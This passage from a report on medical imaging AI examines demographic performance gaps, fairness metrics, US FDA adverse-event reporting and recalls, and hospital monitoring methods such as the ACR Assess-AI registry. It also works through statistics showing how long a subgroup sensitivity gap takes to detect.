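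More worryingly, a model may recognise a patient's group and use it as a shortcut. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained models to predict patients' self-reported race. The models reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. Predictions from body-mass index alone reached only 0.55, and those from diagnoses no more than 0.61. The models could still predict race after the researchers filtered the images until no anatomy was visible. Radiologists generally cannot identify race from medical images, and the researchers could not work out which features the models relied on.

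The result may not hold for every kind of image. According to *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, models trained on heart ultrasound predicted age and sex well, but their predictions of race were weaker and did not transfer well between institutions. The race predictions seemed to rely on other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

A model's ability to infer race also doesn't prove that it uses race to make a diagnosis. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) point out that if a disease is more common in one group, signs of the disease also carry information about the group, so removing all such information would remove part of what the model needs for the diagnosis. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* examined versions of a foundation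 model, a large model that others adapt to their own tasks. The version that encoded race most weakly had some of the largest performance gaps. To find out whether software works equally well for two groups, an auditor therefore has to compare its errors in each group rather than test whether it encodes race.

### Foundation models

Foundation models do not need a diagnostic label for every training image, which could make them less prone to copying doctors' mistakes. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this on CheXzero, a model that learns from X-rays and the text of radiology reports. On 666 X-rays, CheXzero matched or beat three radiologists at detecting three types of abnormality. But how often it missed disease varied more by sex, age and race than it did for the radiologists, particularly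 between Black women and White men.

The researchers then tested 48 findings in a Spanish dataset, and the gap between men and women exceeded five percentage points for 31 of them. The general direction is credible, but the reported intervals are too narrow. For multiple lung nodules, Yang and colleagues report a gap of 24.1 points with a 95% interval from 22.5 to 26.0, based on 102 images. With about 50 images for each sex, the uncertainty should be more than ten points either way.

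*Bias-constrained multimodal intelligence for equitable and reliable clinical AI* (2026) reports much smaller gaps for another model, BiasCareVL: under 1.6 points by sex, 1.2 by race and 5.7 by age. Three human experts had age gaps of 11.8 to 14.4 points, which fell to between 8.5 and 10.8 when they used the model. These figures are for accuracy, averaged over 26 diseases. If 2% of patients have a disease, a model that never detects it is 98% accurate, so two groups could have nearly equal accuracy and very different sensitivity.

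A model can also have small gaps between groups because it performs badly for all of them. *FairLLaVA* (2026) compares models that write X-ray reports. The general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B had the smallest gaps in report quality by race and age, so an audit that measured only those gaps would rank it above the specialised model FairLLaVA. But Qwen2.5-7B scored 16.1 for overall quality, less than half of FairLLaVA's 34.3.

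More accurate models do not reliably have smaller gaps, either. The study of adaptation strategies compared three ways of adapting the same foundation model. One had the best results for all eight findings, but compared with the simplest method, it narrowed the gaps for some findings and widened them for others.

### Whether corrections survive a new hospital

Developers can reduce a performance gap between groups in several ways, such as rebalancing the training data, training the model to ignore demographic information or adding synthetic images of under-represented patients. A hospital that buys the software needs to know whether the correction will work on its own patients. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined such corrections in radiology, dermatology and ophthalmology in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. Corrections that closed gaps on data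 similar to the training data did not reliably do so on data from elsewhere.

Newer methods have mixed results. *CIPHER* (2026) reports a higher average AUROC and narrower gaps when the data change. *FairGen* (2026) describes a method for generating synthetic images. In tests on three outside datasets, the method improved some measures of fairness but not others. The paper describes this as evidence from benchmarks, not validation in clinical use. Such validation is rare. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026), a review of 78 studies in one area of ultrasound, found that 11 had checked results by group. Five of the 11 found significant accuracy gaps of more than five points, and none of the 78 had validated a correction prospectively, on new patients as they arrived.

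Parikh and colleagues show mathematically that when a disease becomes more or less common in some groups, sensitivity and specificity within each group stay the same, as long as patients with the disease look the same on the images as before, and so do patients without it. A model with equal error rates across groups will therefore keep them equal, but a model adjusted to flag the same share of every group will no longer do so. In one of their experiments, the gap in the share flagged grew from 2 to 19 percentage points as prevalence diverged. In a second model, built for equal error rates, the gap in error rates stayed at or below about 5 points.

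This favours equalising error rates, but the condition is strict. A new hospital may also have different scanners or see patients at a later stage of disease. Images of patients with the disease then look different, and the guarantee no longer holds.

### Which gaps count as bias

The tuberculosis study shows why researchers can agree on the numbers and still disagree about whether software is biased. The first and last rows of this table come from patient counts inferred from the published percentages.

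| | Women | Men |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share with tuberculosis | 13.7% | 8.0% |
| Sensitivity | 94.6% | 79.5% |
| Specificity | 57.7% | 80.4% |
| Positive predictive value | 26% | 26% |

The software misses about one in five men with tuberculosis, compared with one in 19 women with the disease, so its sensitivity is worse for men. Its specificity is worse for women, and more than two in five women without tuberculosis get a false alarm. A nurse who looks only at flagged patients would see no difference, because about a quarter of flagged patients of either sex have tuberculosis.

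Tuberculosis was more common among the women, so no adjustment short of perfect accuracy could make all these measures equal. Parikh and colleagues found a similar trade-off in two chest X-ray tasks after making disease rarer among the women in their data. When they trained a model to detect fluid in the lungs and aimed to equalize its error rates between the sexes, the gap in error rates fell from 10 points to 2, but the gap in positive predictive value rose from 8 points to 13. For enlarged hearts, the gap in error rates fell from 9 points to 1, and the gap in positive predictive value rose from 9 to 15. Overall ranking performance barely changed.

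Someone therefore has to choose a measure. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue for the rate of missed disease, at least in triage, because a patient the software wrongly labels healthy waits longer for care. They want this rate to be equal across groups, even if the disease is rarer in one of them. Their argument is persuasive for tuberculosis, where a false alarm leads to a sputum test but a missed case can leave someone untreated and infectious. It would be weaker for software whose false alarms lead to biopsies. Physics World's *AI algorithms in radiology* reports that Paul Yi, a radiologist who led a 2025 review of the subject in *Radiology*, and his co-authors doubt that any measure will ever suit every case. They also want vendors to disclose their thresholds, because changing the threshold can change the gap between groups.

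Giving each group its own threshold can equalise one error rate. In the tuberculosis study, a lower threshold for men would have caught more of their cases but also raised more false alarms. The data included only 44 men with the disease, too few to set that threshold precisely. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues add that each added characteristic multiplies the number of thresholds, and that the software would need data on each patient's group. Equalising both error rates can require deliberately making the software worse for one group, which they consider ethically doubtful.

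Some gaps may reflect how hard the images are to read. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues do not expect software to perform equally well at every age, and the human experts in the BiasCareVL comparison had larger gaps between patient age groups than the model did. Comparing software with radiologists who read the same images can show whether the software widens or narrows an existing gap, but not whether that gap is acceptable.

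All these comparisons assume that the reference standard is equally good for every group. Suppose 100 women have a disease, but radiologists recorded it in only 80 of them, and software trained on their reports finds 72 of the 80 and none of the other 20. Its measured sensitivity is 90%, but its true sensitivity is 72%. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) examined whether poor labels caused the gaps in a chest X-ray model's performance. It found that radiologists disagreed with the labels in roughly one case in ten, at broadly similar rates across groups, and concluded that label errors were probably not a major cause. That is reasonable evidence against random errors, but this check would not reveal disease that was missing from the labels and that the radiologists also missed. Laboratory tests mostly avoid this problem, though Bosman and colleagues still had to exclude about 120 people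 who lacked a conclusive reference result.

Race is also a poor stand-in for the things that affect an X-ray. Gichoya and colleagues define it as a social, political and legal construct and distinguish it from genetic ancestry. Yi and co-authors warn that racial categories from one society may not make sense in another, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues note that the race people report can change with their age or social position. A racial gap in an audit could come from past infections, body size, older scanners or late diagnosis, and each has a different remedy.

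That is a reason to record other factors as well as race, not instead of it. If patients receive worse care because of how others see their race, the harm will appear as a gap between racial groups, and nobody can find that gap unless the data include race. Recording the likely causes of a gap would help explain it, but each added factor divides the patients into smaller groups. In the tuberculosis study, the software's sensitivity was 95.2% in underweight patients and 66.7% in those who were overweight or obese. The second figure appears to be based on 18 people with the disease, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 41% to 87%.

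## Adverse event reports and recalls in the United States

Researchers found the gap between men and women in the tuberculosis study because they had the software's score, a laboratory result and the patient's sex for the same people. The FDA rarely has all three once a product is on sale in the United States. It relies heavily on reports that companies and hospitals file when they suspect that a device has hurt or could hurt someone.

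### Who must report, and to whom

Part 803 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Medical Device Reporting* (2021), covers deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. An injury is serious if it is life-threatening, causes permanent impairment or needs treatment to prevent permanent impairment. A malfunction is a device's failure to perform as intended or to meet its specifications, including any claims in its labelling. It is reportable only if a recurrence would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury.

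| Who reports | Deaths | Serious injuries | Malfunctions | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manufacturer | To the FDA | To the FDA | To the FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Importer | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Hospital or other user facility | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the manufacturer, or to the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | No duty | 10 working days |

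Manufacturers have only five working days to report an event if it requires action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or if the FDA has asked for faster reports. User facilities include nursing homes and outpatient imaging centres but not doctors' offices. Individual clinicians and patients can report voluntarily.

An event is reportable even if the device only "may have" contributed to the harm, including through user error. eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* also requires the manufacturer to investigate each event and try to obtain missing information. But nobody has to report an event if a qualified person, such as a doctor or a biomedical engineer, reasonably concludes that the device did not cause or contribute to it.

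The FDA publishes adverse event reports in its Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database, which it updates monthly after removing trade secrets and private details. FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns against using the reports to calculate event rates or compare devices. Many events go unreported, a report does not prove that the device was at fault, and the database does not show how often a device is used.

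### What the reports on AI devices contain

MAUDE has no field that identifies AI devices, so researchers have to match reports to the FDA's AI list by clearance number, product category or name, and their totals differ as a result. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) started with the roughly 950 devices on the list and arrived at 823 cleared devices and 943 reports from 2010 to 2023.

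Very few of these reports concerned software that reads scans, and only two fell in the category for radiology triage software. A laboratory system for identifying microbes accounted for 319 reports and a consumer blood glucose meter for 275, together 63% of the total. Babic and colleagues state that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, but this is inconsistent with their table, where the four largest product categories account for 82%.

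The reports often lack basic details. None of the 943 gave the location of the event. The date was missing from 32%, compared with 22% of reports on medical devices in general, and the reporter's occupation from 30%, compared with 13%. Some of the difference may come from the glucose meter, whose users report problems from home and do not always answer the maker's questions.

The official categories can also mislead. Both deaths in the dataset involved users of the glucose meter, and neither family blamed the meter. In another report, software that models blood flow in the heart's arteries gave a negative result for a patient who later needed urgent treatment. The maker filed this as an injury, then traced the false negative to a mistake by one of its analysts.

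An earlier analysis of 266 reports, from 2015 to October 2021, covered more imaging. However, 184 of the reports concerned one model of mammography machine, and most of the problems were mechanical, such as parts that moved without a command or scans that stopped midway. Only 25 reports were mainly about an algorithm producing a wrong result. *From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 review, cites the earlier analysis's finding that 16% of the reports described actual harm. Mistakes in using the devices made up 7% of the reports but were about four times as likely as device problems to involve harm.

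Adverse event reports often contain too little information to tell whether the AI was involved. Handley and colleagues reviewed 429 reports on AI devices in 2024 and judged 108 of them (25%) to be potentially related to the AI. Another 148 (34%) contained too little information to decide. A later Reuters search, described in *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, found at least 1,401 reports on listed AI devices between 2021 and October 2025. At least 115 of these mentioned software, algorithms or programming.

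Almost no adverse event reports or recalls are on record for radiology software sold without a machine. In *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*, the consultancy Hardian Health found none in ten product categories containing 244 devices, including 83 triage products and 32 products that look for signs of cancer. It missed two reports that Babic and colleagues had found in the triage category, but two is still very few for a category of that size. Hardian Health considers it unlikely that the products are unused or never make mistakes, and concludes that users and makers are not reporting. That is the most plausible explanation, since such products do make mistakes. Qure.ai's triage program, for instance, missed 11 of the 201 cases of pneumothorax in its premarket test.

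### What reporting does catch

Incident reports work best when a failure is obvious to the person using the device. One report alleged that Sonio Detect, which analyses prenatal ultrasound images, labelled fetal structures as the wrong body parts. Anyone who knows the anatomy can see such an error on the screen. Samsung Medison, which owns the software's maker, told Reuters that the report did not indicate a safety issue.

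Reports can also draw attention to a product that has changed. Reuters found that the FDA received eight reports about the TruDi system, which guides instruments during sinus surgery, in the roughly three years before its maker added AI, and at least 100 afterward. The increase could reflect wider use or more publicity, and the current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no credible evidence that the AI caused any injury. Still, the increase gives the FDA a reason to investigate, which is what a reporting system can reasonably provide.

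Adverse event reports can also reveal rare but dangerous faults. Babic and colleagues describe two reports of a patient-monitoring platform that failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. Nobody was seriously hurt, but the fault could kill someone if it recurred. Recognizing that danger did not require many events or a comparison between patients.

### Recalls

A recall is a maker's removal or correction of a product that, in the FDA's view, violates the law. For software, the correction may be an update, so a recalled product may stay on the market. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* that makers usually recall devices voluntarily, but the FDA can order a recall if a maker fails to deal with a device that endangers health. The agency puts the most dangerous problems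 in Class I and the least dangerous in Class III, the reverse of how it numbers its risk classes for devices.

The most widely reported figures come from *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025). The paper matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recall events involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). It counted each pairing of a recall number with a device as a separate event, so one fault that affected several devices could count several times. Makers attributed 109 of the events to diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 to delays or loss of function.

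Of the 182 recall events, 43% occurred within a year of clearance, about twice the figure for all 510(k) devices. The comparison is of how early the recalls came, not how many devices makers recalled, although Reuters described it as twice the recall rate. The 691-device study discussed earlier, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, found that makers had recalled 5.8% of AI devices, a lower rate than for other 510(k) devices. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm Lee and colleagues' numbers.

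*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 AI devices up to August 2024 and separates software from machines.

| Type of AI device | Devices | Recalled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 903 | 43 (4.8%) |
| Radiology | 692 | 30 (4.3%) |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |
| Software alone | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |

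Two thirds of the recalled products included hardware, so some of these recalls may have had nothing to do with AI. According to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, nearly a quarter of the 1,614 entries now on the FDA's AI list are in categories for scanners and other imaging systems, where the AI typically does tasks such as reducing image noise.

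Recalls may be more common among devices with weak clinical evidence. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7). Ren and colleagues found that makers had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one, but the evidence was weaker after they adjusted for other characteristics. Devices whose documents did not say whether a study had been done had an estimated recall risk 1.39 times as high as devices with a study, with a 95% interval (0.84 to 3.52) that includes no difference.

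Public reports do not seem to have prompted many of these recalls. Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 had no matching entry in either MAUDE or the safety notices that European regulators publish. Some matches may be missing because the researchers searched by the names of makers and devices. But a maker can also learn of a fault from its own tests or customer complaints without any report reaching the public.

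Recall records are no better suited to finding demographic gaps. Chen and colleagues sorted 162 recalls of AI devices by cause and attributed 68 (42%) to software design, compared with 7% of recalls for all 510(k) devices. The 42 causes in their tables include storage problems and mixed-up labels, but none refers to unequal performance between patients. A maker that recalled a product because it missed disease more often in women than in men might well record the cause as software design.

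Clinical studies done before a recall rarely give information by demographic group. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* examined 43 recalled devices, 13 of which had a reported clinical study. One of those studies gave information by sex and two gave it by age.

### Why a gap between groups leaves no trace

Suppose that detection software for mammograms misses more cancers in one group of women than in another. This disparity can show up in MAUDE only if someone notices the individual misses. When the software and the radiologist both miss a cancer, the woman gets a normal result. Her cancer may be found a year or more later, perhaps at another hospital. The doctors who find it may not know that software was involved, and they have little reason to suspect it because radiologists also miss cancers without software.

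If they do suspect it, they still have to decide whether the miss is reportable. Hardian Health argues that a missed cancer should be, since the patient could die. The regulation partly supports this, because an injury can be reportable without any malfunction. But software with a stated sensitivity of 90% will miss one cancer in ten even when it works as described. Babic and colleagues point out that a single wrong prediction cannot show whether such software is malfunctioning. A hospital could also reasonably conclude that the cancer was too faint for anyone to see, and not file a report.

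False alarms are even less likely to produce a report. An unnecessary biopsy is worrying and unpleasant, but it is usually not a serious injury as the regulation defines it. If healthy women in one group had twice as many false alarms as those in another, the FDA might receive no reports about it.

Adverse event reports may not identify the patient's demographic group. eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what information must I submit* lists the patient details that a manufacturer must supply if it can reasonably obtain them: an identifier, age, gender and weight. Race and ethnicity are not on the list. MAUDE has fields for both, but a report shows them only if someone filled them in.

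Complete demographic fields would still not be enough, because a gap is a difference between two rates and the reports contain only events. For each group:

Reports = patients with the disease × (1 − sensitivity) × share of misses reported

Suppose the software reads the mammograms of 1,000 women with breast cancer, and one in 20 missed cancers leads to a report. The FDA sees only the number of reports, not how many cancers the software missed or how many women had cancer.

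| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women with cancer | 800 | 200 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 80% |
| Missed cancers | 80 | 40 |
| Reports to the FDA | 4 | 2 |

In this example, the software misses cancer in 10% of the women who have it in group A and 20% in group B, but the FDA receives four reports about group A and only two about group B. If the software missed 10% in both groups, it would miss 20 cancers in group B instead of 40, and the FDA would receive one report about that group instead of two. The ten-point gap in sensitivity therefore produces only one extra report.

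Unequal reporting could hide even that. If misses in group B were half as likely to lead to a report, the FDA would again receive four reports and one, the same as for software with no gap. This is plausible because patients who find it harder to get care may also be less likely to have someone trace a late diagnosis back to an old scan.

### Pulse oximeters

A pulse oximeter is a clip, usually worn on a finger, that estimates blood oxygen by shining light through the skin. It doesn't need AI, but most oximeters used in hospitals reach the US market through the same 510(k) route as imaging software. Skin pigment also absorbs light, and since at least 1990 small studies have reported less accurate readings in people with dark skin.

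In December 2020, Michael Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the study that prompted regulators to act. They used hospital records to compare oximeter readings with laboratory measurements of arterial blood taken at nearly the same time. They counted how often the true oxygen level was below 88% when the oximeter read 92% to 96%, a range that would reassure most clinicians.

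| Patients | Black patients | White patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| University of Michigan | 11.7% | 3.6% |
| 178 other hospitals | 17.0% | 6.2% |

At both sets of hospitals, the oximeter was about three times as likely to miss a dangerously low oxygen level in a Black patient as in a White one. A nurse who saw a reading of 94% could not tell that it was wrong, and so had nothing to report. The researchers could measure the gap because they had both correct and incorrect readings, a reference standard to compare them with, and the patients' recorded race. Race was only a stand-in for skin colour, which the hospitals had not recorded.

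Imaging software will often be harder to check in this way. Hospitals take arterial blood from many seriously ill patients as part of their care, but women with a normal mammogram do not have a biopsy to confirm the result.

The FDA proposed new draft guidance for oximeter makers in January 2025. Its 2013 guidance had suggested testing on at least ten people, including at least two with dark skin or 15% of the group, whichever was larger. The draft recommended at least 150 participants, including many more with dark skin. This would make it easier to find a gap in accuracy between skin tones before a device is sold, but the draft came more than four years after the Michigan study and more than three decades after the early reports.

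### Ordering a study after sale

The FDA can order manufacturers to carry out surveillance of their devices after sale instead of waiting for outside researchers. Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act allows this for class II and class III devices if a failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences, or on other grounds such as significant expected use in children. Software that looks for strokes or cancers could plausibly qualify.

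Hardian Health quotes the FDA's description of section 522 surveillance as "active, systematic, scientifically valid collection" and analysis of data. An order could supply data that incident reports lack, for example by requiring a maker to follow a known number of patients and report sensitivity by sex, age and race. But the FDA first needs a reason to investigate a particular product, and MAUDE reports are unlikely to reveal a demographic gap. The studies of AI devices described above counted reports and recalls, not section 522 orders, so they do not show whether the FDA has ever used this power for imaging AI.

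The FDA also needs people who can judge the results. Reuters reports that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one FDA unit left or lost their jobs in early 2025. Their work included checking whether AI models performed worse over time. The health department says the FDA is still recruiting AI specialists.

Babic and colleagues propose that makers send the FDA an update every three months if they have significantly changed a product's training data or the conditions of its use. The updates could include performance in different demographic groups. This would be a substantial improvement on waiting for complaints, and Hardian Health notes that the EU already requires periodic safety reports. But Babic and colleagues accept that the patients using a device can change without its maker knowing. To calculate error rates, the maker would also need hospital records showing which patients turned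 out to be ill.

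## Measuring cleared products in hospitals

Hospitals already hold most of the records needed for such a calculation. For each scan a product reads, a hospital usually has the software's result, the radiologist's report, and some details of the patient and scanner. Sometimes it also has a later biopsy or diagnosis. In 2024 the American College of Radiology (ACR), a professional body for US radiologists, introduced a registry called Assess-AI to collect these records and compare hospitals.

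### How a scan reaches the registry

A participating hospital installs software from the American College of Radiology (ACR) on its own network, and the software assembles three records of each scan. The table is based on the ACR's *Assess-AI Ingest Specification* (2024).

| Record | Required | Optional |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Product's result | Result, manufacturer, model, software version, date | Age, sex, race, ethnicity |
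| Radiologist's report | Text of the final report | Age, sex, race, ethnicity, radiologist's coded identifier |
| Image file | Coded patient and scan numbers, scan date | Age, sex, ethnicity, scanner make and model, image settings |

Before the data leave the hospital, the software replaces patient, scan and physician identifiers with codes that only the hospital can reverse. It also removes identifying details from the report text. According to the American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI FAQs*, the date of the scan is the only protected health information the registry needs.

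The registry then sends the text of each report to a large language model with a question, such as whether the radiologist reported a brain bleed. The model returns "positive" or "negative". If this output matches the imaging product's result, the scan counts as concordant.

Each month, a hospital can compare its concordance rate for each product with the national rate, as the American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI Report User Guide* (2025) explains. If disagreements increase, staff can download the cases, reverse the codes inside the hospital's network and look for a cause, such as a new scanner.

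The American College of Radiology lists at least 12 uses that the registry covers, including brain bleeds, pneumothorax and breast density, but not breast cancer. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reported that four health systems were fully live in the registry, with dozens more joining.

The dashboards in the 2025 guide show the age and sex of patients across the registry, but not concordance by sex, age or race. A hospital could calculate those figures from its own cases if it had submitted the optional fields. Otherwise it can learn that a product agrees with its radiologists less often than elsewhere, but not which patients are affected.

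### The radiologist's report as reference standard

The ACR calls the language model's answer "surrogate ground truth" because no radiologist has checked it. The answer can be wrong if the model misread the report or if the radiologist who wrote it misread the scan.

Even rare errors in reading reports can substantially distort a product's measured accuracy. In *Real-World Performance Evaluation of a Commercial Deep Learning Model for Intracranial Hemorrhage*, Chavoshi, Mansuri and colleagues (2025) tested a cleared brain-bleed detector on a year of head CT scans, using GPT-4o to read the reports. The detector caught 81.5% of 3,136 recorded bleeds, compared with 93.6% in the tests for its FDA clearance. But GPT-4o's specificity was 97% on a test of 100 reports. If it wrongly recorded a bleed in just 1% of the scans that had none, about 450 of the 3,136 recorded bleeds would be false, and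 the detector would correctly have left nearly all of those unflagged. A detector that caught 93.6% of real bleeds would then appear to catch about 80%.

The measured drop could come largely from the labels. It matters here whether the language model's false positive rate is 1% or 3%, and a test on 100 reports is too small to settle that. The drop could also be real, since the detector did worst on the kinds of bleed that are plausibly hardest to see. It caught 75.2% of small bleeds and 95.9% of large ones. Chavoshi and colleagues report that performance also varied with patient demographics.

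Software looks better than it is when the cancers that radiologists missed are left out of the count. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography system on past scans of 115,973 women in the UK and followed their records for 39 months. The system's sensitivity was 91.3% when the researchers counted only cancers that the screening services had found at the time, and 54.1% when they added cancers found later, including at the next screening. Some of the later cancers were probably invisible on the first scan, so 54.1% may understate how well the software detects visible cancers. A registry that relies on reports can only produce the first kind of figure, which omits cancers found later.

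Concordance also mostly reflects agreement on healthy patients. *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) describes a study at the US hospital group Northwell Health in which software and radiologists agreed on 97.8% of 32,501 scans for lung clots. They agreed on 98.18% of negative scans and 93.75% of positive ones. Like high overall accuracy, a high concordance rate can hide many missed cases, so an auditor needs separate agreement rates for positive and negative scans in each group of patients.

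If a hospital lets software report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, it loses even this imperfect standard, because there is no second opinion to compare with the software's result. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists could read a random sample of those X-rays.

### Looking for changes in the images

One way to avoid the problem of labels is to check whether the images have changed. In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) simulated this with 130,486 photographs of the retina. They first trained a model to detect diabetic eye disease, and its sensitivity ranged from 50% to 79% across ethnic groups. The lowest figure came from only 261 images of Native American patients, most of them without the disease. Still, with differences this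 large, a change in who attends a clinic could change the model's overall error rate.

They then trained a second model to distinguish the original images from a new batch. This model can do no better than chance if the two sets are alike, so if it does better on images it has not seen before, the sets differ.

With about 1,000 images, this test caught every simulated shift towards lower-quality images or towards patients with other conditions. It also easily detected a switch to patients of a single ethnicity that had been uncommon in the original data, though few real hospitals would change so abruptly. It was much worse at detecting a shift in the balance of men and women, which it caught 79% of the time with 30,000 training images. A hospital that records patients' sex could detect that shift by counting its male and female patients.

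A change in population also does not prove that accuracy has changed. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tried a similar approach on chest X-rays at two UK hospital trusts, using a platform whose maker employs several of the researchers. At one trust, the platform flagged 78 of 898 X-rays as unusual, and about 90% of these had visible causes such as poor positioning or implants. Flagging such X-rays is useful for quality control. But the cut-off was designed to flag a little under 10% of the X-rays, so the number flagged is not evidence of drift.

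Simpler checks can catch serious failures. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring 17 algorithms that the Mayo Clinic built for its own radiologists. For two of them, the weekly count of scans processed fell to zero. In one case, staff had changed the name of a type of MRI scan, so the scans no longer reached the algorithm. An accuracy audit would have missed this because the algorithm had produced no results to check.

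### Following results over time

The other main approach is to track the software's results, its agreement with radiologists or, ideally, patient outcomes. Hospitals can plot these measures on a control chart, which flags values outside their expected range. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* explains that narrower limits catch problems sooner but produce more false alarms.

Luis and colleagues used a version of the chart that adds up evidence scan by scan. For each finding, the chart compares how often the software reports it with the rate expected from the patients' age and sex. An alarm means the odds of a positive result appear to have doubled or halved. Most findings stayed stable in both products. A few triggered alarms, including mediastinal mass, but the researchers tested many findings without correcting for the number of tests, so some alarms may have been due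 to chance.

The researchers also asked radiology staff to accept or reject the software's results over ten sessions. Agreement stayed flat at one trust, but at the other it rose from about 70% to 83%, according to their statistical model. Staff there may have learned when to trust the software, or may have stopped checking it carefully. Without an independent diagnosis, the researchers could not tell which, and either would look like an improvement in a registry.

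Google's mammography system is a clearer example of monitoring that worked. In 2023, Kelly and colleagues ran it at 12 London screening sites without letting it affect women's care. Within about two weeks, they noticed that it would have recalled 11.3% of women for further tests at one of the two screening services and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. They raised the threshold, and the system's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. Its ability to rank scans had barely changed, but the original threshold came from 2016 data and did not suit the newer scans.

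In the earlier scans, the system had recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer scanner model and 6.3% of those imaged on an older model from the same manufacturer. If one district used the newer scanner and another used the older one, this gap in recall rates could look like a difference between the ethnic groups living there.

The researchers found no systematic gaps by age, ethnicity or deprivation in the large set of past scans. But for the 1,132 women of mixed ethnicity, the system's sensitivity was 4.8 percentage points below the first reader's, with a 95% interval from 16 points below to no difference. One missed cancer in 21 would produce a gap of that size. The London deployment included only 73 cancers, too few to measure sensitivity by ethnicity.

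Newer statistical methods search for the groups of patients who have fared worst, including groups nobody thought to check. *Who experiences large model decay and why? (2025)* presents a method for finding subgroups with an unusually large fall in performance, either over time or when a model moves to a new setting. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health (2025)* describes a search for the group, above a minimum size, whose results changed most between two periods. These methods still need enough patients with known diagnoses. None of the hospital studies described here found that a product had become less accurate for one demographic group.

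### How long a ten-point gap takes to find

Suppose a hospital takes 20,000 chest X-rays a year, 2% of them show a disease, and 10% of patients belong to a particular subgroup. If the disease is equally common inside and outside the subgroup, the hospital sees 400 cases a year, 40 of them in the subgroup. Suppose also that the software catches 85% of cases in the subgroup and 95% in other patients.

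The sample-size formula from the tuberculosis example needs a small change because the groups are no longer equal. If there are k times as many cases outside the subgroup as in it, the number needed in the subgroup is:

n = [1.96 × √((1 + 1/k) × p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)/k)]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

In this example, k is 9, p₁ is 0.85, p₂ is 0.95, and p is their weighted average, 0.94. The bracket equals 0.491 + 0.306 = 0.797. Squaring that and dividing by 0.01 gives 63.5, so the hospital needs 64 cases from the subgroup and 576 from other patients. At 40 subgroup cases a year, collecting them takes about 19 months. The subgroup needs fewer cases than the 140 per group calculated earlier because the large comparison group gives a precise estimate for everyone else.

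| Subgroup compared with other patients | Subgroup patients needed | One hospital | Ten similar hospitals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity 85% and 95% | 64 with the disease | 19 months | 2 months |
| Sensitivity 80% and 90% | 99 with the disease | 2.5 years | 3 months |
| Sensitivity 90% and 95% | 214 with the disease | 5.4 years | 6 months |
| Specificity 90% and 95% | 214 without the disease | 6 weeks | Under a week |

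The last two rows both show a five-point difference. A hospital can find the gap in false alarms in six weeks because it has nearly 2,000 healthy subgroup patients a year, but finding the gap in missed disease takes more than five years. Similarly, Kelly and colleagues could correct their threshold quickly because every woman screened counted toward the recall rate, whether or not she had cancer.

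These times apply to finding a gap that was there from the start. To show that sensitivity in the subgroup had fallen from 95% to 85%, the hospital could compare cases from before and after the drop. It would need 140 cases from each period, which is three and a half years of data each. By then the maker would probably have changed the software. The times also assume a single test at the end. A hospital that tested every month would need a stricter standard to avoid false alarms, and therefore more cases.

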